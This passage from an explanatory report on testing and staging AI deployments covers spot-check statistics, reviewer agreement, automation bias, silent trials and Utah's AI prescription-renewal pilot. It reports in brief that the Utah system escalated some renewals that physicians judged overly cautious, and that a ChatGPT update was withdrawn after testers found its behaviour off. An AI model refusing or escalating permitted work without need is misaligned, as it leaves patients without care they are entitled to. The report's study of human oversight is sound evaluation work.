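Finally, the form should ask for a reason with every flag and leave space for doubts that fit none of the questions. A guest essay in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot points out that a "fail" without a reason helps nobody. The space for doubts matters because the author of a rubric can't foresee every problem. In 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off in an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update anyway and soon had to withdraw it.

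Some experimental evidence suggests that rubrics leave out things experts can see. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising attorneys assess legal work written by a model at three levels of quality. Some attorneys scored each piece against a rubric, and others picked the better of two. The combined choices had a mean rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The gap was much smaller for single judgments, which matched the intended order 66.9% of the time with comparisons and 54.2% with rubrics. The researchers created the quality levels by changing the prompt, so real drafts may differ in other ways. More importantly, picking the better of two drafts does not establish that either is acceptable, so the agency still needs its rubric. But it has good reason to read what reviewers write in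 the space for doubts.

### How many checks

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen drafts and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. This is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

If experts check 300 of the benefits agency's claims and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 400 claims a year. This rules out the intolerable rate of 2%, but showing that the rate is within the 0.5% target takes about 600 checks with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

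If reviewers do find errors, the exact bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding that many or fewer:

| Serious errors found | Bound after 300 checks | Bound after 600 checks | Bound after 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.21% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.39% |

Two errors in 300 checks therefore leave the agency unable to rule out a rate of 2%. Even a good model, one that makes serious errors on 0.5% of drafts, would produce two or more in 300 checks about 44% of the time. With 600 checks, the agency can accept up to six errors, because the bound is then just under 2%, and the same model would pass about 97% of the time. Showing that the model meets the target is much harder, because it requires 600 checks without an error. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance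 of achieving that.

Testers often underestimate these numbers. In the Singapore pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, gave the estimate mentioned earlier of 10,000 prompts, when about 92,000 are needed. At a failure rate of 0.01%, 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average. For 99.99% confidence of seeing at least one failure, the chance of seeing none has to fall to 0.01%, so the number of prompts *n* must be at least ln(0.0001)/ln(0.9999).

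The bound also assumes that the agency checks only one sample. Suppose it finds an error, adjusts the prompt and draws a fresh 300 drafts, repeating this until a sample has no errors. If the adjustments leave the true error rate at 1%, each sample has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, and there is a 22% chance that at least one of five samples will contain none. The agency should therefore report every round of checks, including the failed ones.

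### Which drafts to check

All these bounds require a random sample. The agency has to list every draft the claim covers and use a random number generator to choose from the list. It can't use the first 300 drafts to arrive or the 300 that caseworkers have open, because either set may differ from the rest.

A random sample can contain very few drafts from a small group. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, 600 checks will include about 30 of their claims, and even if those 30 checks find no errors, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 9.5%. With stratified sampling, the agency divides the claims into groups and draws a random sample from each, perhaps 150 from the self-employed. It then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all claims, as it did with test claims near the income limit.

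Risk-targeted sampling directs expert review to the cases where errors seem most likely. Disagreement between models helps identify difficult cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with each other on 93% of texts in general but only 60% of those on which models disagreed. Simpler signals, such as length and wording, may not work. Borgohain and Mariathas used such features to try to predict which medical answers physicians would disagree about, and did little better than chance.

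A targeted sample finds more errors for the same effort, but its results must be reweighted to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose a second model disagrees with 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 replayed drafts. Reviewers check 200 of those and find six serious errors, then check 100 of the other 9,000 and find none. Each of the 200 represents five drafts and each of the 100 represents 90, so the estimate is 30 errors (6 × 5) in 10,000 drafts, or 0.3%. Without reweighting, six errors in 300 checks would give 2%.

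This estimate is much less certain than it looks. A single error among the 100 would have added 90 errors to the estimated total and raised the estimated rate to 1.2%. The 100 clean checks are compatible with an error rate as high as 3% among the other 9,000 drafts, and those errors alone would put the overall rate at about 2.7%. If the reviewers had checked only the drafts on which the models disagreed, they could not have estimated the overall rate, even by reweighting. Targeted checks help find faults to fix, and the agency should pay for them in addition to its random sample.

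Researchers sometimes choose a targeted sample for good reasons and say so. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained annotators checked 60 replies from models that gave emotional support. The researchers deliberately oversampled an uncommon kind of reply, and the paper warns that the sample was not meant to show how common that kind is.

The same caution applies to agreement figures. In *UDHRBench* (2026), on how models answer questions about human rights, two annotators cross-checked about 6% of the answers and agreed on 81.9%. They chose the sample so that at least a third of it was answers one of them had judged out of line with human rights, so their agreement on all the answers could be higher or lower.

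### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who almost never flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose that in a practice round two caseworkers each check the same 200 drafts of difficult test claims:

| | Second reviewer: serious error | Second reviewer: no serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: serious error | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First reviewer: no serious error | 4 | 188 | 192 |
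| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

They agree on 192 of the 200 drafts, or 96%. But each flags 4% of drafts, so if they flagged at random they would still agree on 92.3% (0.04² + 0.96²). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieve:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.96 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. If each reviewer had flagged half the drafts, the same 96% agreement would have given a κ of 0.92. *EnterpriseVal* proposes using a measure to decide on deployment only if κ is at least 0.6, and otherwise revising the rubric.

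Kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians gave identical ratings 83% to 87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18, which the paper treats as a known artefact. For the same reason, *LP-Eval* (2026), on model-written statements of law, reports Gwet's AC1 instead, with a value of 0.96.

A low kappa should not be dismissed as an artefact when the errors are rare and serious. AC1 for the two caseworkers is also 0.96, but they flagged 12 drafts between them and agreed on only four. A deployer should publish the whole table, because the few drafts that either reviewer flagged are the ones that matter.

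### How often professionals agree about models' work

How much expert raters agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. *MKA* (2026) tests models on professional tasks, and its human raters agreed almost perfectly on whether an output met concrete factual, numerical and structural requirements. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored answers to one set of diagnostic cases agreed about three quarters of the time. The results below are not directly comparable because the studies use different scales and statistics.

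| Work under review | What the experts judged | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks | Whether an output met a concrete criterion | 99.8% | *MKA* |
| Answers to German clinical questions | Whether an answer was correct | 84.1%, κ 0.61 | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* |
| Answers to health questions | Whether an answer met a set criterion | Unanimous on 77.5% of cases | Borgohain and Mariathas |
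| Diagnostic cases (NEJM Healer) | Score against a rubric | 77% | *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* |
| Work from several occupations | Which of two pieces was better | 71% | *GDPval* |
| US legal research | Yes/no criteria written by attorneys | κ 0.64 | Nagl |
| Thai bar-exam essays | Overall score | Krippendorff's α 0.36 | Nagl |

Krippendorff's α is another chance-corrected measure, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) explains the low figure for the Thai essays. Three examiners graded the same 15 answers, and most of their disagreement came from three answers involving a point that the grading regulation did not cover. Without those three answers, α was 0.73. Adding a sentence to the regulation would probably have helped more than giving the examiners more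 training. The benefits agency should look for the same pattern by listing the drafts its reviewers disagreed on and noting which rule each one depends on.

Disagreement was much less concentrated among particular physicians in HealthBench. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusually strict, lenient or erratic physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, although this is partly because the same votes were used to measure quality. Replacing the harshest reviewer would therefore have reduced disagreement very little. It might reduce disagreement more elsewhere, since the psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues studied each applied their own standard consistently, and these standards differed considerably.

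### When reviewers miss errors

The rule of three assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a share *s* of serious errors, the bound after *n* clean checks rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*). When they miss half, the bound after 300 clean checks is 2%, and the agency can no longer rule out the error rate it considers intolerable. When they miss two thirds, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did on average, the bound is 3%.

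The agency can estimate *s* by planting errors. A colleague alters 40 correct drafts so that each contains a serious error, and mixes them in with the others. Nagl notes that examination bodies similarly give markers hidden scripts with known scores to check whether the markers' standards have drifted. If the caseworkers catch 20 of the 40, *s* is about 50%, with a 95% interval from 34% to 66%. At the low end, the bound after 300 clean checks is 2.9%. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the model's own, so they should resemble mistakes the model has made.

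Double review gives another estimate of how many drafts contain serious errors. In the practice round, suppose a third reviewer confirms that all 12 flagged drafts do. The first two reviewers each flagged eight drafts, including four that both flagged, which suggests that each catches about half. If they miss errors independently, the total is about 8 × 8/4, or 16, so both missed about four. But reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle errors, so the true total is probably higher.

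Reviewers also raise false alarms, and the correction for a model judge with known error rates works for them too. Let sensitivity be the share of faulty drafts they flag, and specificity the share of sound drafts they pass. If they flag a share *q* of all drafts, the corrected error rate is

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose reviewers flag 12 of 600 drafts (2%), with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.5%. The estimated share of drafts with errors is then 0.015/0.495, or about 3%. If the specificity were 98%, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 12 flags. When errors are this rare, a small mistake about specificity can greatly change the estimate.

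False alarms take little work to remove. The agency can have two more caseworkers examine each of the 12 flagged drafts and count only the confirmed errors. Specificity is then close to 100%, and the correction becomes *q* divided by sensitivity. Missed errors take much more work to find because they could be in any of the other 588 drafts.

When drafts are plentiful, it is usually better to review more of them once than to have two people review each one. Suppose there is time for 600 reviews and each reviewer independently catches half the errors. If 600 drafts are reviewed once each and reviewers find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. Two reviewers per draft would together catch 75% of the errors but cover only 300 drafts, so the same result would give a bound of 1.3%. Double review is still useful on a smaller random subset, to estimate how much the reviewers miss.

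### Seeing the model's answer first

A reviewer who has read a confident answer may find it hard to imagine a different one. The clearest evidence that this affects labels comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, either unaided or after seeing a model's suggestions. When each label was decided by a majority vote of five people, the overlap with GPT-4's labels was 40% for unaided crowdworkers and between 81% and 87% for those who had seen the suggestions.

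The researchers then used the labels to score the model that had made the suggestions. Its F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although the model had not changed. The suggestions did not save time, but they did make the reviewers agree with each other more, so a deployer could mistake agreement caused by the model for evidence of a well-written rubric.

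These were crowdworkers on a subjective task. Experts on a factual one may be more resistant, but they can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI tool. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. A useful tool would be wrong far less often, so the size of the drop may not apply to real use.

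Training does not seem to stop experts from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference may come from missing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

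One trial appears to point the other way. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared clinicians who saw an AI system's diagnosis before forming their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. The two groups scored 85% and 82%, not a significant difference, and the first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the trial measured how well clinicians diagnosed patients with help from a system that was usually right. Following such a system improves the average result but does harm when the system is wrong, and a spot check is meant to find those cases.

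The order of review can also change what a deployer reports. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded models' answers before seeing the automated grades. Their scores correlated at only 0.54 with the automated ones. Once they saw the automated grades, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. People can accept a grade they would not have given, so this isn't necessarily bias. But a deployer who had only asked the annotators to review the automated grades would have reported 96% approval without learning how far the scores differed.

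The safeguard is simple when people and a model do the same task. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a lecturer marked 35 exam papers before looking at any of the model's grades, and kept the two sets of scores in separate spreadsheets until both were final. The benefits agency has a harder problem, because its reviewers have to read a draft to judge it. They can still decide from the documents whether the claimant is eligible and for how much, record that decision, and only then open the draft and explain any difference.

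Reviewers take longer when they decide each claim before opening the draft, so the agency should test whether the extra time is worthwhile. It can give them two similar sets of 40 drafts with planted errors, one to read in the usual way and one to open only after deciding the claim. If they catch 20 errors in the first set and 34 in the second, 300 clean checks would bound the error rate at about 1.2% when reviewers decide first, compared with 2% when they read in the usual way. The usual method would need about 510 clean checks to reach the same bound, so deciding first is the better use of reviewers' time if it takes less than 1.7 times as long per draft.

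## Silent trials and staged rollout

Spot checks on written or replayed claims can't show how the model will handle next month's claims, or what caseworkers will do with its drafts. The agency in the invented benefits example can learn this only by using the model, and then the model's mistakes may reach claimants. A staged rollout limits the damage by starting with use that affects nobody and relaxing the checks only when the results justify it. To move to the next stage, the agency must pass a gate, which is a condition it set in advance.

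### What each stage adds

| Stage | New evidence | Who bears the risk | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Errors on live inputs, and how often the model produces nothing usable | Almost nobody, apart from the privacy risk of processing real data | Too many serious errors, or live inputs unlike the test set |
| Review of every output before use | How people work with the outputs and what they change | People affected by errors that reviewers miss | A failed gate, or reviewers who miss too many planted errors |
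| Review of every output afterwards | Which errors reach people, and how quickly someone can put them right | Everyone affected, until the review catches up | An error that nobody could reverse in time |
| Sampled review | Rarer errors, complaints and trends over larger numbers | Everyone affected, mostly with no check at all | A sampled error rate above the limit, or one grave incident |
| Wider use | Results for new offices and new groups of people | More people, including some the earlier stages never covered | The same conditions, applied to each new group separately |

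Risk increases most when reviewers start checking outputs after they are used instead of before, because they can then repair the damage from a bad output but can't prevent it. This may be acceptable when a payment is £10 too low and the agency can top it up the following week, but it is much harder to defend when a refusal causes someone to lose their home.

In the benefits example, a caseworker signs every decision at every stage because the agency's claim covers only that use. The agency gradually reduces a second check by an independent expert. The expert first reviews drafts before the caseworker sees them, then reviews them after the caseworker has signed, and finally reviews only a sample. To drop the caseworker's signature, the agency would need a new claim and new evidence.

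The agency can also limit how many claimants each stage exposes to the model. If it sends 5% of claims (about 170) through the model in the first month, only three or four drafts would contain a serious error, even at the intolerable rate of 2%. The agency also has to keep enough caseworkers to return to the old process, because a stopping rule is of little use without them.

### The silent trial

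*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial that kept a model from being deployed unchanged. The model read ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, and predicted which of them had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development, but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it was tested on new patients with clinicians unaware of its predictions.

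The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. The model was an image classifier, and the hospital could eventually establish which kidneys were obstructed, whereas the benefits agency often can't establish the right answer for its claims. But a test set built from older material will never contain a fault like the changed image format, and the agency could easily face a similar one if claimants start photographing forms that they used to post.

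The agency's silent trial also produces decisions free of the model's influence, because caseworkers decide the live claims without seeing its drafts. Once the drafts go into use, the agency can get such decisions only by withholding the drafts from someone. It should therefore store both the drafts and the decisions from the trial, and have experts examine every case where they differ and a random sample of cases where they match.

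Some of those differences will turn out to be the caseworker's mistake. The agency then knows that it has wrongly refused someone, and it can't leave the refusal in place to avoid interfering with the trial. It should decide beforehand who will see the differences and how soon, and correct any wrong decision once the trial has recorded it. A silent trial can't show how caseworkers behave when they have a finished draft in front of them, so the agency has to test that in the next stage.

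### A gate that can stop early

If the agency commits to checking a fixed 600 drafts, it has to check the remaining 560 even when serious errors in three of the first 40 have made it clear that something is wrong. Stopping whenever the results look good or bad would make a lucky pass more likely. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed in the 1940s for inspecting military supplies, lets the agency review the results after each draft without raising that chance.

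The test compares two possibilities, that the true rate of serious errors is 0.5% (the agency's target) or 2% (its intolerable rate). The agency accepts a 5% risk of stopping a model whose rate is 0.5%, and a 5% risk of passing one whose rate is 2%. After *n* drafts with *k* serious errors, the score is

*k* ln(0.02/0.005) + (*n* − *k*) ln(0.98/0.995).

Each error adds 1.386 to the score and each clean draft subtracts 0.0152. The model passes when the score falls to −2.944, which is −ln(0.95/0.05), and the agency stops when the score rises to +2.944. The experts keep checking while the score is between these two values.

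| Serious errors so far | Model passes at draft | Agency stops if the latest error came by draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 287 | – |
| 2 | 379 | – |
| 3 | 471 | 82 |
| 4 | 563 | 175 |

The model passes after 194 clean drafts, and each error adds about 91 to the number of clean drafts required. Two errors never stop the trial, but a third does if it comes by about draft 82. If the true rate is 0.5%, the test takes a little over 300 drafts on average. It can take a long time when the true rate lies between the two values, so the agency caps it at 600 drafts. If the result is still undecided then, with five to eight errors, the model stays at its current stage.

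A model can pass without meeting the 0.5% target. One with a true error rate of 1%, twice the target, has about a 45% chance of passing within the 600 drafts, because the test is designed only to separate 0.5% from 2%. Even after 194 clean drafts, the 3/*n* bound is about 1.5%, three times the target. Errors that experts miss weaken this test, as they weaken spot checks. If experts catch only half the errors, a model with a 2% error rate shows errors in 1% of drafts, so its chance of passing is also about 45%, not the 5% the agency meant to accept. The agency should therefore measure how many errors its experts miss before it relies on the gate, and set the test's two rates lower to compensate.

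The agency repeats the test at each stage, since a model that did well in the silent trial may do worse once its drafts affect how claims are handled. With four gates, even a model that is exactly on target has up to a 19% chance of being stopped at least once. When that happens, the agency should look for a cause. If it changes the model or the prompt, the count restarts from zero and the failed attempt stays on the record.

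### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions. Doctronic, the company behind it, charges $4 and covers about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). State law reserves renewals for licensed clinicians, so the company needed an exemption from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend rules to let a firm test a product.

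The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system confirms the patient's identity, matches it to a photograph of the label or bottle, and checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If all seems well, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

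The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what the company will measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for the company to meet. In a later agreement with another firm, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce required over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000.

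There was little evidence about renewals before the launch. In *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The agreement cites a company study with a similar figure, in which treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations and the leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But treating a new sore throat is a different problem from renewing a heart drug that a patient has taken for six years.

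#### Is the gate 250 in total or 250 per drug?

Published accounts differ because the rule changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines, rather than each drug, advances separately once 250 prescriptions have been filled within that group, and the office must still approve the move. The agreement lists medicines in at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and women's health. If those are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

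This is an improvement, because a good record on allergy tablets is very little evidence of how a system will handle blood thinners. But it is still mainly a count of cases. A system could reach 250 with ten bad renewals or with none, and the office would have to decide whether that was good enough.

#### What the agreement figures mean

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the AI escalated a case instead, physicians considered the escalation right 69% of the time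 and overly cautious 31% of the time. The state called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome," according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Neither account gives the number of cases, but it can be roughly estimated from data that journalists at KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns. If those 13 are the 3% that neither physician approved, physicians reviewed roughly 370 to 520 renewals over the nine months, and the five-month figures are based on fewer. With 300 cases, a rate of 91% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

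Fewer than 600 completions out of 2,317 requests is under 26%, which doesn't fit neatly with the 72% figure. The 72% may leave out many patients who gave up or asked for medicines that were not on the list. The state could clear this up by publishing the counts at each step.

The 97% also overstates physicians' agreement with the system, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but not lower it. Suppose second physicians would have asked for more information on 9% of all the recommended renewals, as the first ones did. Both physicians queried 3%, so the second would have queried another 6% that the first had approved. Both would then have approved only 85%.

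By the same reasoning, two physicians would agree with each other on 88% of the recommended renewals (85% + 3%), slightly less often than one physician agrees with the AI. This makes it plausible that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, as the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board claim. It also suggests that much of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors. But, as with the tender reviewers in Australia, agreement doesn't show that the physicians or the AI are right. The reviewers worked for the company and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician wouldn't know about it.

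A system that approved everything would also have agreed with physicians fairly often. Physicians favoured renewal in about 74% of all cases, assuming they would have renewed the prescriptions where they called the AI's decision overly cautious. The AI matched them in about 85%. It clearly did some useful sorting of cases, though less than a figure of 91% or 97% suggests.

Even at 97%, Doctronic would have failed the gate that the state set for Legion. This may not count against Doctronic. If two physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, a system can't agree with them 98% of the time unless they defer to it. Physicians may differ less about Legion's medicines, because its list is narrower. If they don't, a very high agreement gate could select for reviewers who no longer check the system's decisions.

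#### Objections and outside checks

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, complaining that the board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust doses and check for side effects, and that patients who skip this review can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

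The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. That is a fair answer about phase one if the physicians review carefully, but it doesn't address the later phases in which the AI acts first.

In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed another complaint, that the AI can't see patients' full medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office replied that ordinary renewals often happen without them too. Covering doctors approve requests in batches, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone. The office acknowledged that this comparison has a weakness, because the pilot treats long-term illness, where recent test results matter most. It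 recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that has since come off the list, and asking people on blood thinners extra questions about bleeding. The office conceded that nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals "with confidence", partly because the people who choose to use the service may be unusual.

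The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to oppose any move to renewals without prior review until independent evidence supports the change. It objected that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and it wanted evaluators to find out whether the system misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some groups worse than others. Answering those questions requires following up with patients, because comparing two opinions on the same file doesn't show what happened to them.

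Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported that no independent evaluation was planned as of March. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since started one. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are conducting it, rather than an official auditor, and that they were still working on it in November. The office's earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents in about the first three months and rated the disagreements as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. It based those ratings on the company's own analyses and had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

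#### The expansion and the position now

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system write initial prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot by Nolla Health, which treats mild acne with creams and gels. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews those for the next 500 after they are issued, and after that reviews a weekly sample. The state also approved a third renewal service and a pelvic-floor therapy programme, but neither had begun by 8 October.

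The rules for these newer treatment pilots are tighter. According to the state's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move on only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no case in which the system proceeded despite a condition that should have stopped it. The company must report any severe adverse event to regulators within 24 hours, and the whole service then returns to full review. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but a severe adverse event doesn't automatically trigger a return to full review.

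Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, although its executives had told the Associated Press in July that they expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, ABC News, 2026). Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250. The initial 12-month term ended in October, and the office had to decide on any extension. It has presumably granted one, because Nonalgorithmic describes the service as open on 19 November, but neither Nonalgorithmic nor the state's FAQ reports that any group has entered phase two.

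### A rollout with a comparison group

Utah's figures can't show whether patients do better or worse than with an ordinary renewal, because nobody measured ordinary renewals in the same way. A study in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), did have a comparison group. It covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had access to AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model, and others did not. The tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a possible serious mistake. The clinician still makes every decision.

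Independent physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that using the tool across Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

Patients' reports were less conclusive. At follow-up, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. The physicians also rated visits from the written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. In addition, OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study. Still, these weaknesses applied to both groups, so they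 distort the comparison less than they would distort a single agreement rate.

The changes Penda made to its tool and rollout may be the most useful part for other deployers. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for help, so the company rebuilt the tool to run automatically in the background. Even then, about 35% to 40% of visits during an introductory period ended with a red warning unresolved. After Penda had colleagues champion the tool, coached clinicians individually and tracked how each of them responded to warnings, the share fell to about 20%. The same model would have done much less good if the company had simply switched it on, and a silent trial could not have shown this.

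The benefits agency can copy the design with little extra work. While experts are still reviewing every claim, it randomly assigns half the incoming claims to caseworkers with drafts and half to the pairs of caseworkers it chose as its comparator. The experts grade both without knowing which is which. Utah could do something similar by slipping renewals approved by ordinary doctors into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers also queried 9% of those, the 91% figure would look much better than it does now.

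### What a small stage can miss

If one renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm, a stage of 250 cases has a 78% chance of containing no such harm. Utah's first two phases, with 1,250 cases together, still have a 29% chance of containing none, or 88% if the rate is one in 10,000. Phase three offers little help, because reviewers who sample 10% of renewals will see only one in ten of the harmful ones.

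Error rates are less certain for small groups. Suppose blood thinners make up 4% of renewals. The original gate of 250 renewals would have included about ten for blood thinners, and ten renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. People who join early may also be younger, healthier or better with forms than those who join later. A small trial can even miss a fault that isn't rare. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had looked good in an A/B test on a small share of users.

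Each stage needs a minimum length as well as a minimum number of cases. The benefits agency receives about 770 claims a week, so it could collect 194 clean drafts in two days. No claimant would have appealed by then, and the trial would have missed the end of the month, the school holidays and whatever else changes the mix of claims. The agency therefore runs the silent trial for at least, say, six weeks, and delays the final move to sampled expert review until the first appeals have come back. For harms too rare to show up in a stage of any practical size, it has to rely on limiting what the model can do and making mistakes easy to reverse.

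### Why review weakens as the model improves

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, but most rollout plans treat the human reviewer's performance as constant. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Reading a benefits decision is a different task, but the same cause probably applies. After a long run of clean cases, people come to expect another one and stop searching sooner.

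At the agency's target rate, one draft in 200 contains a serious error. If a proper check takes half an hour, caseworkers spend 100 hours checking for each error. Meanwhile the queue grows, and nobody notices a skipped check because the draft was almost certainly fine. A caseworker who signs every draft unread will be right 99.5% of the time and will look productive.

A better model can lead to worse decisions if caseworkers check its drafts less carefully. Suppose 4% of drafts contain serious errors and caseworkers catch 80% of them, so 0.8% of signed decisions are wrong. The supplier then improves the model so that only 2% of drafts contain serious errors, but caseworkers relax and catch only half of them. Now 1% of signed decisions are wrong. The agency would see better drafts and fewer corrections, and might well treat both as reasons to move to the next stage.

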